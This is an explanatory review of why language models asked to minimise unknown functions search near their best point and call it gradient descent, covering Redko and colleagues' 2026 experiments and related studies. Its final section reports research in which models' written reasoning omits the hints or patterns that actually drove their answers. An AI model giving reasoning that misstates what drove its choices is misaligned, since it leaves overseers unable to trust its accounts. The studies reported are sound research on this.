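# Why language models describe gradient descent when asked to optimise: the next-token objective or optimisation code in the training data

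## What was observed and the two explanations offered

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. It assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word), picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Researchers use these models to search for good solutions to numerical problems. The researcher describes a quantity to minimise, the model suggests a candidate solution, and a program calculates the quantity for that candidate. The result goes into the prompt before the model suggests the next candidate.

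When language models are asked to minimise a function they know nothing about, they tend to suggest candidates close to the best one so far. When they write out their reasoning, they often describe this as following a gradient, although they are given no gradient. Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, documented both the suggestions and the descriptions and offered two guesses about the cause. One is the training objective, which is to predict the next piece of text. The other is the training data, which include code for numerical optimisation.

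The suggestions and the descriptions need separate explanations, because a model could suggest points near its best one so far for one reason and call that a gradient step for another. Similarly, a chess player may find a move by feel and then explain it with a principle from a book.

### Training, slopes and black boxes

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Pretraining, the first stage of training, runs over a huge body of text and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, so that the model gives high probability to each token given the tokens before it. For a text of tokens $w_1,\dots,w_T$ and weights $\theta$, training pushes down the quantity

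$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1}).$$

The next-token objective scores the probability that the model gave to the token that came next, so the best a model can do is match the real frequencies. If a phrase continues with "left" 60% of the time and "right" 40% of the time, a model that assigns those probabilities gets the lowest loss, and one that puts everything on "left" does much worse. Always emitting the most probable token, called greedy decoding, is a separate setting that the user picks when generating text.

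Post-training comes next and usually includes instruction tuning, in which the model learns from examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. Many recent models write reasoning text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The method a model names there is its stated strategy. The points it proposes may not fit that method, so they have to be checked against it.

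Gradient descent is the textbook way to minimise a function whose slope one can calculate. The gradient $\nabla f(x)$ points in the direction in which the function $f$ rises fastest, so the method moves a short way in the opposite direction and repeats:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla f(x_k).$$

The step size $\eta$ sets how far to move. For example, the function $f(x,y)=x^2+3y^2$ equals 4 at the point $(1,1)$, and its gradient there is $(2,6)$. A step size of 0.1 leads to $(0.8,\,0.4)$, where the function equals 1.12. Developers train language models by applying versions of this method to the weights. The use at issue here is different, because when somebody asks a finished model to minimise a function, the weights stay the same and only the text in the prompt changes.

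In black-box optimisation, the searcher can choose a point and learn the function's value there, but not its slope. It can estimate a slope by trying two nearby points and dividing the difference in value by the distance between them, but a full estimate in $d$ dimensions takes $d+1$ evaluations, all of which count against the budget. The harder problem is deciding where to look. Trying points near the best one so far (local refinement) improves a decent answer, while trying unvisited regions uses up trials but may reveal a much better one. Greedy search, which is unrelated to greedy decoding, spends nearly all its trials on local refinement.

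Classical black-box methods build the trade-off between exploration and exploitation into their formulas. Bayesian optimisation uses the values seen so far to fit a statistical model that gives a prediction $\mu(x)$ and an uncertainty $\sigma(x)$ for every point, and then tries a point where the prediction is good or the uncertainty is large. CMA-ES draws candidates from a normal distribution and adapts its centre, width and shape as results come in. Redko and colleagues write a classical method's next proposal as $x_{k+1}=q(\theta_k)$, where the state $\theta_k$ changes after every result, and a language model's as $x_{k+1}=q(\theta,c_k)$, where the weights $\theta$ are fixed and the context $c_k$ grows. New results change the language model's context but not how it turns that context into a proposal.

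### Models as optimisers before 2026

In *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the practice of prompting a model with its own past attempts, which they called OPRO, for Optimization by PROmpting. In one test, they had a model fit a straight line to 50 data points by finding its slope $w$ and intercept $b$. They started from five random pairs, showed the model the best 20 pairs so far with their errors, and asked for new ones. They left the formula out of the prompt because a model that has it can often calculate the answer directly.

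It worked on a small scale. GPT-4 needed about 4 to 6 steps when the true values lay inside the starting region, and 38 to 50 steps when they lay far outside it. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the error falls along the pairs (8, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 5), so a good next step is (8, 4), and GPT-4 was the most likely of their three models to try it. The researchers described the models as proposing "a descent direction". Moving downhill is the right thing to do on a problem with a single minimum. Local, downhill-looking proposals were therefore known before 2026, as was the habit of describing them in the language of descent, though in this case the researchers chose the language.

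A second line of work made the word "gradient" common in a looser sense. *TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) presents a tool for improving prompts, code and other text, in which one call to a language model criticises a piece of text and another rewrites it in response. The tool copies the structure of software for training neural networks and calls the criticism a gradient, a usage Yuksekgonul and colleagues describe as "a metaphor". They print the ordinary update, which subtracts the gradient from the current value, beside its textual counterpart. In the textual version, the model receives the current text, the criticisms and an instruction to incorporate them, without measuring a slope or subtracting anything.

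In *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined how far the metaphor holds. They note that step size has no counterpart in the textual version. They also optimised prompts using feedback based on deliberately wrong answers, such as the correct result of an arithmetic problem plus a random whole number. If written feedback worked like a gradient, wrong answers should make the prompts worse, but they found no significant loss of accuracy on three sets of questions. They could have missed a modest loss, since even the larger comparisons had only about a 79% chance of detecting a big one. They think the feedback mostly teaches general habits, such as answering in the right format, and seldom anything about a particular question.

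By the time of the 2026 experiments, published papers on language models were using "gradient" loosely, even for advice written in English. A model that calls its next guess a gradient step may be using the word just as loosely.

### The fifty-trial experiments

Redko and colleagues gave language models problems of pure black-box search. (The same paper has a second half, on writing fast programs for graphics processors.) The prompt told the model that it was "optimizing an unknown black-box function" and asked for values of x and y that made the function as small as possible. It then gave:

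- the permitted range of each variable
- the number of the current trial
- the best loss so far (the loss is the function's value, so lower is better)
- every earlier attempt with its loss
- a ban on repeating any earlier point

The model had to answer with only a pair of numbers in a fixed format. The prompt gave the best loss on a separate line without its coordinates, so to work from that point the model had to find the matching entry in the history.

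There were four sets of problems:

- *Functions* contains 100 two-dimensional problems, made by combining elementary functions at random, with many local minima (dips that are lower than their surroundings but not necessarily the lowest point overall).
- *Physical* contains 100 two-dimensional problems that come from equations for physical systems, with disturbances that vary over time. Here the prompt said that the model was tuning the parameters of a physical system.
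- The other two sets, of 48 problems each, come from BBOB, a standard benchmark for black-box optimisers published in 2009. One has two dimensions and the other five. The prompt for these named the benchmark, though not the particular function.

Every method had 50 trials per problem. The three models were OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, DeepSeek-V3.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. DeepSeek-V4-Pro is by far the largest, with 1.6 trillion weights.

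The plain model had three competitors. The first was CMA-ES. The second was Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and a language model described in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026). In the original version of Centaur, CMA-ES proposes a point on every trial. On 30% of trials, a language model receives that proposal, the centre, width and shape of the CMA-ES distribution, and a selection of past results. The model can then substitute its own point, which it does in 95% to 100% of these cases, depending on the model. CMA-ES updates its distribution using the result either way. The third competitor wrapped the language model in Monte Carlo tree search, which keeps a branching record of attempts, chooses which branch to extend by a rule that favours less-explored ones, and samples several candidates from the model at a time.

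Two measurements describe the shape of a search. Coverage is meant to capture breadth. Take the average position $\bar{x}_k$ of the first $k$ points and the distance $r_k$ from there to the farthest of them. Draw a disc of that radius and divide its area by the area $S$ of the permitted region:

$$\mathrm{Cov}_k=\frac{\pi r_k^2}{S}.$$

Normalised trajectory length is meant to capture straightness. It divides the distance between the first and last points by the total distance travelled from point to point:

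$$L=\frac{\lVert x_K-x_1\rVert}{\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\lVert x_{k+1}-x_k\rVert}.$$

A search that marches in a straight line scores 1. A random walk of 50 points scores about 0.14.

The figures below, from Redko and colleagues, are averages over the three models. Each pair of wins has the plain language model first.

| Problems | Wins against CMA-ES | Wins against Centaur | Wins against tree search | Coverage, model / CMA-ES | Straightness $L$, model / CMA-ES |
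|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functions | 82–18 | 81–19 | 87–13 | 35% / 45% | 0.62 / 0.16 |
| Physical | 40–60 | 33–67 | 54–46 | 22% / 71% | 0.68 / 0.17 |
| BBOB, two dimensions | 26–22 | 23–25 | 29–19 | 26% / 37% | 0.66 / 0.18 |
| BBOB, five dimensions | 13–35 | 10–38 | 25–23 | 20% / 41% | 0.53 / 0.11 |

Straightness is the most consistent result in the table. Every language model took a far straighter path than CMA-ES on every set of problems, usually by a factor of three or more. In the plotted examples, the models often move along a line, which either reaches a minimum quickly or keeps the search going in a poor direction.

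The language models' results against CMA-ES were more mixed than one would expect from greedy searchers. On the Functions set, the models won by more than four to one. Redko and colleagues attribute this to the many local minima, which let a greedy searcher find a fairly good solution near any starting point. On the Physical set, where good solutions are isolated, the models lost, but not heavily. DeepSeek-V4-Pro lost 40–60, and a fair coin tossed 100 times gives a split at least that uneven about once in eighteen tries. On BBOB, the results were close to a draw in two dimensions, but the models clearly lost in five, even in longer runs of 75 and 100 trials.

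Both measurements can be misleading. Coverage depends entirely on the farthest point, so one stray guess can inflate it. A searcher that crosses the unit square from one side to the other along a single line also gets a coverage of about 79%, despite having looked at almost none of the square. This may partly explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 71% on the Functions set, well above the 45% of CMA-ES and an exception to the general finding of low coverage. Straightness, by contrast, can be too low. CMA-ES scatters its candidates around a moving centre, so its point-to-point path zigzags even when the centre travels in a straight line. Its low score therefore partly reflects how it samples, and the gap between 0.66 and 0.18 overstates the difference in where the two searches are heading.

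The tree search result also limits what one can conclude about the models themselves. In tree search, the same models covered 79% to 96% of the region on average, so they could evidently produce widely spread points when the surrounding program arranged the prompts differently. But they then explored too much and rarely exploited what they found, which Redko and colleagues attribute partly to the settings they chose.

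A study by Ferreira and colleagues gives some independent support for the narrowness. Models tuned 14 settings of a small language model's training run. In one arm, a Qwen model with 27 billion weights received the history of trials and suggested the next configuration, much as in the black-box experiments. Its average move from one trial to the next was 0.057, against 0.580 for CMA-ES and 1.382 for random sampling, and after 24 hours it had barely improved on its starting configuration. The experimenters had switched off the model's thinking mode, so local refinement does not seem to need a long written argument about gradients first. However, the task did give the model a good reason to make small moves, because many configurations ran out of memory and failed, and the prompt warned about this. The model's failure rate was 1%, against 56% for random sampling.

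### Ten random points and five proposals

In a normal run the model chooses all its own points, so a new point near the best one is often also near the last one. Redko and colleagues ran a follow-up probe to distinguish the two. They drew ten points at random, evaluated the function at each, gave the model the list as if it were a history of earlier attempts, and asked for five more. (Their main text places the ten points on a two-dimensional sphere, but their protocol draws them uniformly from the unit square, which fits the bounds in the prompt and is presumably what they did.) Because the points were random, there was no particular reason to search near the tenth.

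The probe used two prompts, the ordinary black-box prompt and the same text with "Optimize like Bayesian optimization!" added as a final line. The first version of the paper describes the probe for two models, and the later version for three.

In every case, the next proposal was closest to the best of the ten points, not the most recent one. A proposal placed at random in the square would be closest to the best point only about one time in ten, so this result is unlikely to be due to chance. The five proposals then moved in short steps. Adding the line about Bayesian optimisation made no visible difference.

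That last result is weaker than it looks. The model can infer what to imitate from a single exclamatory sentence, but the sentence gives it nothing to calculate with, and a real Bayesian optimiser will also sample close to the best point when its settings favour exploitation. The probe does show that the models read the list, found its lowest value and worked from there, which rules out the simpler idea that they merely continue from whatever came last.

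The evidence about the models' words comes from the same probe. The prompt asked for only numbers, without explanation, but the models wrote out reasoning on the way to an answer. Redko and colleagues interpret this reasoning as showing that the models "attempt to mimic a gradient strategy" to justify each proposal. In the first version's description of the protocol, they write that the model in every condition "describes a gradient strategy to justify a local perturbation" of the best point seen.

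The claim about the models' language rests on one reasoning excerpt per condition, selected by the researchers. The paper does not report how often the models mentioned gradients, which could be in nearly all of their traces or only a minority. It also does not report how often they named another method, or how often they calculated a numerical slope before using the word "gradient". The evidence on the geometry of the proposals is stronger because it comes from measurements over hundreds of problems.

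### Two versions of the explanation

The explanation changed between versions of the paper. In the first version, from May 2026, Redko and colleagues speculated that the greedy behaviour comes from the training objective, but conceded that exposure to numerical optimisation routines in the training data remained a possible cause.

The later version reverses the emphasis. It says that a model that knows nothing about the function draws instead on its "knowledge of optimization as a subject", which leads it to search close to the best point so far. The training objective is now a secondary explanation that "may also" contribute. The later version describes this objective as rewarding the model for predicting "the single most likely next token". That description is loose, because the next-token objective rewards accurate probabilities for all the candidates. Anyone who argues that the objective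 leads to greedy search has to account for this difference.

The newer account is also broader than the concession it replaced, because it covers optimisation as a subject and not only optimisation code. Material on the subject includes textbooks, lecture notes, forum answers and research papers, which discuss Bayesian optimisation and random search as well as gradient descent. Redko and colleagues also use "prior knowledge" to mean everything in the fixed weights, whether from pretraining or post-training, so their later explanation does not specify which stage taught the model to search in this way.

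Both explanations can be true, since the objective is the means by which a model learns from the text. They differ on what would happen if the objective or the text changed. If the objective is responsible, a model trained in the same way on text with no optimisation in it should still search greedily once it can do the task, whereas if the text is responsible, different text should produce a different kind of search. A corpus full of gradient descent would also account for the word "gradient" with no further assumptions, while the objective alone would not favour that word over any other.

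Neither version of the paper tests either explanation. A test would require changing the training objective while keeping the text fixed, or changing the amount of optimisation text while keeping the objective fixed. Redko and colleagues instead worked with three existing models. All three were trained to predict the next token, and their training data almost certainly included a good deal about gradient descent, so comparing them cannot provide evidence for one explanation over the other.

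## Whether the models follow a gradient or only stay near the best point

Many search rules choose the next point near the best one so far, and most of them never estimate a slope. If the models that Redko and colleagues tested use a rule that doesn't estimate a slope, the gradient descent in the training data might explain only how they describe their search. So it matters which rule the models' proposed points fit.

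### Four rules on one function

Take the function

$$f(x,y)=(x-0.3)^2+4(y-0.6)^2$$

on the unit square. Its lowest point is (0.3, 0.6), where it equals zero. The surface is a valley, because an error in $y$ costs four times as much as an equal error in $x$. Suppose a searcher has tried several points. The best so far is (0.5, 0.5), with a value of 0.08, and the latest is (0.9, 0.1), with a value of 1.36.

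The gradient is $(2(x-0.3),\,8(y-0.6))$, which comes to (1.2, −4.0) at the latest point and (0.4, −0.8) at the best one. With a step size of 0.1, four rules lead to these next points:

| Rule | Next point | Value there |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent from the latest point | (0.78, 0.50) | 0.270 |
| Gradient descent from the best point | (0.46, 0.58) | 0.027 |
| Local refinement | anything near (0.5, 0.5), such as (0.52, 0.47) | 0.116 |
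| Bayesian optimisation | possibly an empty corner, such as (0.05, 0.95) | 0.553 |

Textbook gradient descent takes each step from the latest point. Going back to the best point each time is a modified version. Local refinement allows any nearby point, including the one in the table, which is worse than the point the search started from. Bayesian optimisation may try the corner because there is no information about it yet.

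The earlier point nearest to a proposal can be a misleading guide to whether the model is following a gradient or staying near the best point. The gradient step from the latest point lands 0.28 from the best point and 0.42 from the latest one, so judging by the nearest point would misclassify it as local refinement.

Direction is more informative. At the best point, the downhill direction is (−0.4, 0.8), which is mostly a move in $y$. The minimum lies in the direction (−0.2, 0.1), which is mostly a move in $x$. The angle $\alpha$ between them satisfies

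$$\cos\alpha=\frac{(-0.4)(-0.2)+(0.8)(0.1)}{\sqrt{0.8}\,\sqrt{0.05}}=0.8,$$

so it is about 37 degrees. In a round bowl the two directions coincide everywhere, and a model that has guessed where the bottom lies takes steps in the same direction as a model that follows the slope. A narrow valley separates them. With 25 in place of 4 in the formula, the angle grows to about 59 degrees.

Step length is another clue. With a fixed learning rate, gradient descent takes longer steps where the slope is steeper. In this example, it would move 0.42 from the latest point but only 0.09 from the best one. A model that always moves a few hundredths from the best point, however steep the slope, isn't using gradient descent.

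All of this assumes that the searcher knows the slope, but in black-box optimisation it has to estimate the slope from values. One way is to make a tiny move in each direction. The value at (0.51, 0.50) is 0.0841, which gives a slope in $x$ of (0.0841 − 0.08)/0.01 = 0.41. The value at (0.50, 0.51) is 0.0724, which gives a slope in $y$ of −0.76. These estimates are close to the true slopes of 0.4 and −0.8, but they use two trials. Both trials are right beside the best point, so an observer could not tell from them whether the searcher is measuring a slope or just refining.

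The other way to estimate the slope is to fit a flat plane through points already in the history, which needs no extra trials. Suppose the searcher had also tried (0.2, 0.3), where the value is 0.37. The plane through that point, the best point and the latest point has slopes of 0.7 and −2.5. Its downhill direction is only about 11 degrees off, but it is nearly three times too steep. A step of size 0.1 then leads to (0.43, 0.75), where the value is 0.107, worse than before. A searcher that really estimated slopes from scattered points would make bad moves like this fairly often.

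A model could also follow a much simpler rule, moving from a worse point to a better one and continuing in the same direction. The line from the latest point through the best one continues to (0.45, 0.55), where the value is 0.033. That step would be easy to mistake for a gradient step because it is only 18 degrees from the direction of steepest descent, yet it requires only a comparison of two values. Any sufficiently short step within 90 degrees of steepest descent lowers the function, and in two dimensions half of all directions qualify. A few small improvements in a row are therefore poor evidence that the model estimated a slope.

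### Applying this to the probe

In the probe with ten random points, the next proposal landed near the best point rather than the tenth. This does not fit textbook gradient descent well, because that would start from the latest point. A long step caused the confusion over distances in the example above, but Redko and colleagues describe the steps in the probe as short. The remaining explanations are gradient descent from the best point, the simpler rule of continuing a trend, and local refinement.

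To tell whether the models follow a gradient or only stay near the best point, one would need the angle between their steps and a slope estimated from the values in the prompt. Redko and colleagues do not report this angle. They describe the proposals as stepping "toward the minimum", which would mean that the models had some information about which way to move, but a valley floor, a lucky guess or a continued trend can all produce the same pattern over five steps.

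The six published reasoning excerpts are vaguer than the phrase "gradient strategy" implies. In one, gpt-oss-120b writes "maybe gradient descent approximated" and then chooses slight variations around the best point. In another, it tentatively suggests lowering both coordinates a little. DeepSeek-V3.2 lists two candidates, (0.57, 0.46) and (0.59, 0.48), whereas a gradient step would have produced only one. None of the six excerpts contains a calculated slope, but Redko and colleagues shortened some of them, so a calculation could be in the omitted text.

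In one excerpt, from the prompt that mentions Bayesian optimisation, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's stated reason for choosing a small offset from the best point is to get a better estimate of the local gradient. Taken literally, this is the tiny-move method, which uses a nearby point to measure the slope. The proposals would then show one small move in $x$, one in $y$, and a longer move downhill. Five proposals are enough to see this pattern, but Redko and colleagues do not say whether they looked for it.

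In the fifty-trial runs, the language models found their best values later than CMA-ES did. On the Physical problems they found them at trial 46 on average, against 35 for CMA-ES. On the other three sets the averages were 39 to 43 for the models and 32 to 36 for CMA-ES. The models were usually still finding improvements near the end of their budget, which suggests that they moved in small steps. Gradient descent with too small a step size would produce the same pattern, so this result doesn't show whether the models follow a gradient.

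Local refinement is the safest description of these proposals. Nobody has ruled out gradient descent from the best point, which is a special case of local refinement, but so far the only evidence for it is the vocabulary the models use.

### Searches that do not stay near the best point

Even local refinement does not describe all of the models' behaviour. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had 71% coverage on the Functions problems, compared with 24.1% for DeepSeek-V3.2 and 10.9% for gpt-oss-120b. It also had the best record of the three against CMA-ES there, beating it on 89 of 100 problems. On the Physical problems, however, it had the narrowest search of the three, with 14.4% coverage. A few stray guesses in each run could account for the 71%, but a model that always stayed near its best point would not make them.

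GPT-4 has produced non-local searches. Abbasloo (2025), in *Are Language Models Up to Sequential Optimization Problems?*, asked GPT-4 agents to find the highest point of computer-generated surfaces, with $x$ and $y$ each running from −1000 to 1000. In each round, the agent wrote its strategy and Python code to choose the next batch of points, and a program ran the code and returned the values at those points. On surfaces with one peak, the agents succeeded in all 100 runs, using standard methods such as gradient ascent (gradient descent with the sign reversed). The success rate fell to 36% on surfaces with a few extra peaks and to 4% on the hardest surfaces.

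Abbasloo prints the strategies from two of the failed runs, and both start with a coarse grid over the whole region. One strategy called for a more focused search later, with gradient ascent as one option, but the agent left it unchanged for the remaining 15 rounds. In the other run, the agent searched more finely around its best point, which moved from about (333, 556) to (433, 456) and then to (533, 356). The agent identified the direction of improvement and continued along it, much like the lazy rule above, and ended on a local peak.

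The prompt strongly influenced the use of grids. It included a warning about local peaks and instructions to be patient and explore thoroughly, and it allowed the agents to request many points at once. Redko and colleagues' black-box prompt had none of these features. GPT-4 could evidently use grid search when instructed to search broadly, which is compatible with it searching narrowly when the instructions don't specify how broadly to search.

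A study of materials data is harder to reconcile with local refinement. In *Training-Free Active Learning Framework in Materials Science with Large Language Models*, Wang, Espinosa Castañeda and colleagues (2025) had Claude 3.7 Sonnet pick experiments from four tables of existing results, on steels, polymer films, perovskite crystals and membranes. The model proposed an experiment, a text-matching program picked the most similar entry in the table, and the result for that entry went into the next prompt. The total distance the search had travelled grew at an almost constant rate, with little sign of levelling off. A Gaussian process, a statistical model often used in Bayesian optimisation, travelled the shortest distances and did level off. On the membrane data, the language model travelled as far as a random walk but found the best entry much sooner.

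The set-up may explain part of this wandering. The membrane table has only 73 entries, so the nearest unused one can be some way off. The Gaussian process used the same table but chose entries directly, whereas a program matched the language model's proposals to entries by comparing text. A small change in a number could therefore lead to an entry that was numerically far away. Claude could also use the meaning of the variables to jump to a recipe that looked good on chemical grounds. An unnamed function of $x$ and $y$ provides no such information. Models may fall back on staying near the best point when they have only the values to work with.

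### Two studies of models as numerical optimisers

Ben Amor, Graesser and colleagues (2025), in *SAS-Prompt*, make a much stronger claim, that language models have a built-in ability to perform numerical optimisation. They used it to tune the control settings of a robot that plays table tennis. As supporting evidence, they had Gemini 1.5 Pro minimise two standard test functions, Ackley's and Rastrigin's, both of which are full of small dips. They shifted the functions so that the model could not succeed by guessing zero. Every method had 50 runs of 100 steps, with these average results (lower is better):

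| Method | Ackley, 2 dimensions | Rastrigin, 2 dimensions | Ackley, 8 dimensions | Rastrigin, 8 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting value | 11.26 | 44.07 | 17.20 | 598.80 |
| Gradient descent | 9.49 | 24.40 | 15.59 | 505.29 |
| Adam | 6.22 | 23.14 | 15.10 | 268.93 |
| Nelder–Mead | 8.14 | 23.26 | 15.54 | 426.42 |
| Random search | 11.15 | 43.35 | 17.15 | 589.04 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.38 | 9.02 | 13.71 | 340.87 |

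Adam is a version of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes, and Nelder–Mead moves a small cluster of points downhill without calculating slopes. Gemini came first on three of the four problems, but Adam did better than Gemini on the eight-dimensional Rastrigin function.

But the competing methods were weak for this kind of problem. Gradient descent, Adam and Nelder–Mead are all local methods that tend to stop at the first local minimum they reach. The random search hardly improved on its starting value, which suggests it made only small moves, because a hundred points scattered across a two-dimensional region would normally include a far better one. The comparison included neither CMA-ES nor Bayesian optimisation.

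Gemini's results also make it unlikely that the model was doing gradient descent itself. Gradient descent would have got stuck in the same dips, and on the two-dimensional Rastrigin function Gemini finished at 9.02, compared with 24.40 for gradient descent. The prompt included instructions to explore broadly at first and to try more distant values if the search seemed stuck. In a sample run on a one-variable function, Gemini began by taking bigger and bigger steps in the direction of improvement. By step 13 it had two almost equal values, at −0.719 and −0.711, and it tried the midpoint, which is closer to halving an interval than to following a slope. Ben Amor and colleagues nevertheless call the model's written analysis of the robot's settings a textual formulation of a gradient, again using the term loosely.

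An older study asked whether a model can carry out gradient descent when told to. Guo, Chen and colleagues, in *Towards Optimizing with Large Language Model*, a workshop paper from 2024, gave GPT-3.5 instructions for three named methods on problems with 3 to 48 variables:

- For gradient descent, the model had to calculate the gradient of the loss and update the variables with a given learning rate.
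- For hill climbing, it had to raise or lower one variable at a time by one, then keep the neighbour with the lowest loss.
- For grid search, it had to list all the grid points and find the lowest.

The model began each problem by writing out the loss function from sample data, so it had a formula it could differentiate, not a black box. Guo and colleagues then compared the model's final loss with the loss from a correct run of the same algorithm. Gradient descent came closest, grid search did reasonably well, and hill climbing did worst.

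They attribute the difference to knowledge from pretraining, since gradient descent uses general mathematics and their version of hill climbing had rules that the model would not have seen before. The workload could also explain it. With 48 variables, one step of hill climbing requires calculating the loss of 96 neighbours, while one step of gradient descent requires 48 partial derivatives. When GPT-3.5 was given gradient descent problems with six variables, it finished with a lower loss than the correct run did, so it cannot have followed the procedure exactly.

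Hill climbing went worst, even though the 2026 models search in roughly this way without any instructions, making small moves around the current best solution. How well a model carries out a named method is evidently a poor guide to how it searches when it isn't told which method to use.

### Whether the results in the prompt matter

A searcher that stays near the best point has to use the results to identify that point. Permuted feedback tests whether a model does so. The experimenter keeps the true results in the prompt but attaches them to the wrong trials. In the worked example, swapping the two values would make (0.9, 0.1) look like the best point. A model doing local refinement should then move its search there, while one that relies only on background knowledge would search as it did before.

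Gupta, Hartford and Liu (2025), in *LLMs for Bayesian Optimization in Scientific Domains*, ran this test on a search for genes that change a cell's behaviour in a particular way when switched off. In each of five rounds, the model chose 128 genes from more than 18,000 candidates and received each gene's measured effect and whether it counted as a hit. In a second version of the experiment, they shuffled the results before giving them to the model.

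| Model | Hits with true results | Hits with shuffled results |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.5 | 39.1 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 27.8 | 30.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 53.1 | 54.1 |

These are averages over five datasets, each with five runs. Shuffling did not worsen any model's average, and the shuffled version did better in nine of the 15 combinations of model and dataset. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models are insensitive to experimental feedback.

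False results could hardly lower the scores of two of the models, which were already close to chance. Picking genes at random finds about 30 hits on average across the same datasets, and with true results Qwen did no better than that and Llama only slightly better. Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides stronger evidence because it found far more hits than chance would give, and just as many when the results were false. Its advantage therefore presumably came from prior knowledge about genes.

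Chan and Mora Jimenez (2026), in *Prior or Feedback?*, found the opposite, with a more direct measurement. Their model was DeepSeek-V4-Pro, one of the three in the black-box experiments. Its task was to choose settings for fine-tuning a neural operator, a network that predicts how a physical system evolves. It had 20 trials per run and 12 settings to choose, eight of them numerical and four categorical. Chan and Mora Jimenez went back to decisions in the logs, rebuilt the prompt as it had stood, reassigned the scores among the configurations the model had already tried, and asked for the next proposal again. They then measured how far the new proposal $a'$ lay from the original $a$:

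$$d(a,a')=\frac{1}{12}\left(\sum_{\text{numerical}}|\bar a_j-\bar a'_j|+\sum_{\text{categorical}}\mathbf{1}[a_j\neq a'_j]\right).$$

The numerical settings $\bar a_j$ are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and a categorical setting counts as 1 if it changed and 0 otherwise. One changed category therefore adds 1/12, or about 0.083.

Models' answers vary each time, and any edit to a prompt might change them, so the experiment needed a control. The control kept every score with its own configuration but wrote it in scientific notation, so 0.0129 became 1.29e-2. This changed more characters than reassigning the scores did, but it moved the proposals no further than repeating the original prompt. Reassigning the scores moved the proposals by 0.085 more than the control did (95% interval 0.073 to 0.108), and the effect was positive in all 18 runs tested.

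The model used the scores mainly to revise particular settings. It changed the rollout length (how many steps ahead the network predicts during training) in 14.4% of cases when the experimenters repeated the original prompt, and in 49.6% when they reassigned the scores. The rate of change rose from 15.9% to 40.4% for the loss function, but only from 6.3% to 7.8% for the optimiser.

Several differences may reconcile the two studies, the most important probably being what they measured. Gupta and colleagues counted hits at the end, while Chan and Mora Jimenez looked at the next proposal. A model can change its proposals in response to results without improving them, in which case the final score would be the same with true and shuffled results even though the individual choices differed. Chan and Mora Jimenez say they have not shown the response to be rational or helpful.

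Local refinement is easier with numerical settings than with gene names, because a model can see that a learning rate of 0.001 is close to 0.0012, but to try something near its best gene it has to know which genes behave alike. On one dataset, Llama-3.1-8B found 63 hits when it could consult gene-similarity data but chose the genes itself. The number rose to 163 when Gupta and colleagues had a program use the same data to look up the genes most similar to the model's suggestions. Llama was apparently bad at searching locally when it could not tell from the names how similar the genes were.

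The models and the pace of feedback also differed. Gupta and colleagues used two small models and one from 2024, each of which received results in batches of 128 and had four chances to react. Chan and Mora Jimenez used a much newer model at maximum reasoning effort, and it received each result before making its next choice. No experiment has separated the effects of these factors.

Background knowledge matters in both studies. Before seeing any score, DeepSeek-V4-Pro typically chose a first configuration that beat about 92% of random ones. It also doubled its usual learning rate when the prompt described one physical equation instead of another. An unnamed black-box function removes most of that help, so the model has to rely on the listed values, and the probe shows that it reads them.

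None of this is evidence that the model follows a gradient rather than only staying near the best point. Reassigning the scores changes both which configuration looks best and any slope estimated from them, so either rule predicts that the next proposal will move. The experiment does show that the proposals depend on the scores, at least for this model and task.

### Whether the stated strategy causes the proposal

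Writing "gradient" might lead a model to propose a nearby point, because the word suggests small downhill steps. The model might equally have proposed a nearby point anyway and written "gradient" because it sounds like a respectable reason. The order of the text settles some cases, since a sentence cannot influence a number that comes before it. In the numerical test by Ben Amor and colleagues, Gemini gave its proposed value first and its explanation on the next line, so each explanation could affect only later values. In the probe by Redko and colleagues, the reasoning came first, so it could have influenced the answer.

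The Qwen model that Ferreira and colleagues tested made its small moves with its thinking mode off. Gupta and colleagues also took the version of their system that looks up similar genes and ran it with and without a written reflection and research plan. Without this text, Llama-3.1-8B found fewer hits on all five gene datasets, while Claude 4 Sonnet found more on all five. The text seems to have helped the smaller model and, if anything, hindered the larger one.

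Researchers have tested the link between reasoning and answers more directly on ordinary questions. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models worked examples in which the correct option was always (A). The models often then chose (A) on a new question where it was wrong, and gave plausible arguments for it without mentioning the pattern. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut the reasoning short or inserted a mistake and checked whether the final answer changed. The answer often changed on some tasks but stayed the same on others.

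Reasoning models, which are further trained to think at length before answering, can also omit what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) planted hints to the answer in the prompt. When a hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

In these experiments, the questions had known answers and the researchers planted the influence themselves, so the percentages do not carry over to numerical search. But in numerical search too, a fluent reason for a choice can leave out what drove it. It also matters how much the choice depends on the text. If a model calculated two slopes on the page and then subtracted a multiple of them from its current point, the point it proposed would very probably depend on that working, because few models could get the same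 result without it. The excerpts from Redko and colleagues contain no such calculation. A phrase such as "maybe gradient descent approximated" does not specify a direction or a distance, so something else has to determine the coordinates.

In other cases too, models' choices don't always follow their stated plans. One of Abbasloo's agents wrote that it would change its method but didn't, and in bandit tasks, where a player chooses repeatedly among options with unknown payoffs, models can reason correctly and still choose greedily. On balance, "gradient" in these traces looks more like a label for staying close to the best point than a procedure the models carried out. The evidence for this is indirect, because nobody in these studies removed the word from a model's reasoning, or replaced it with the name of another method, to see whether the next point changed.

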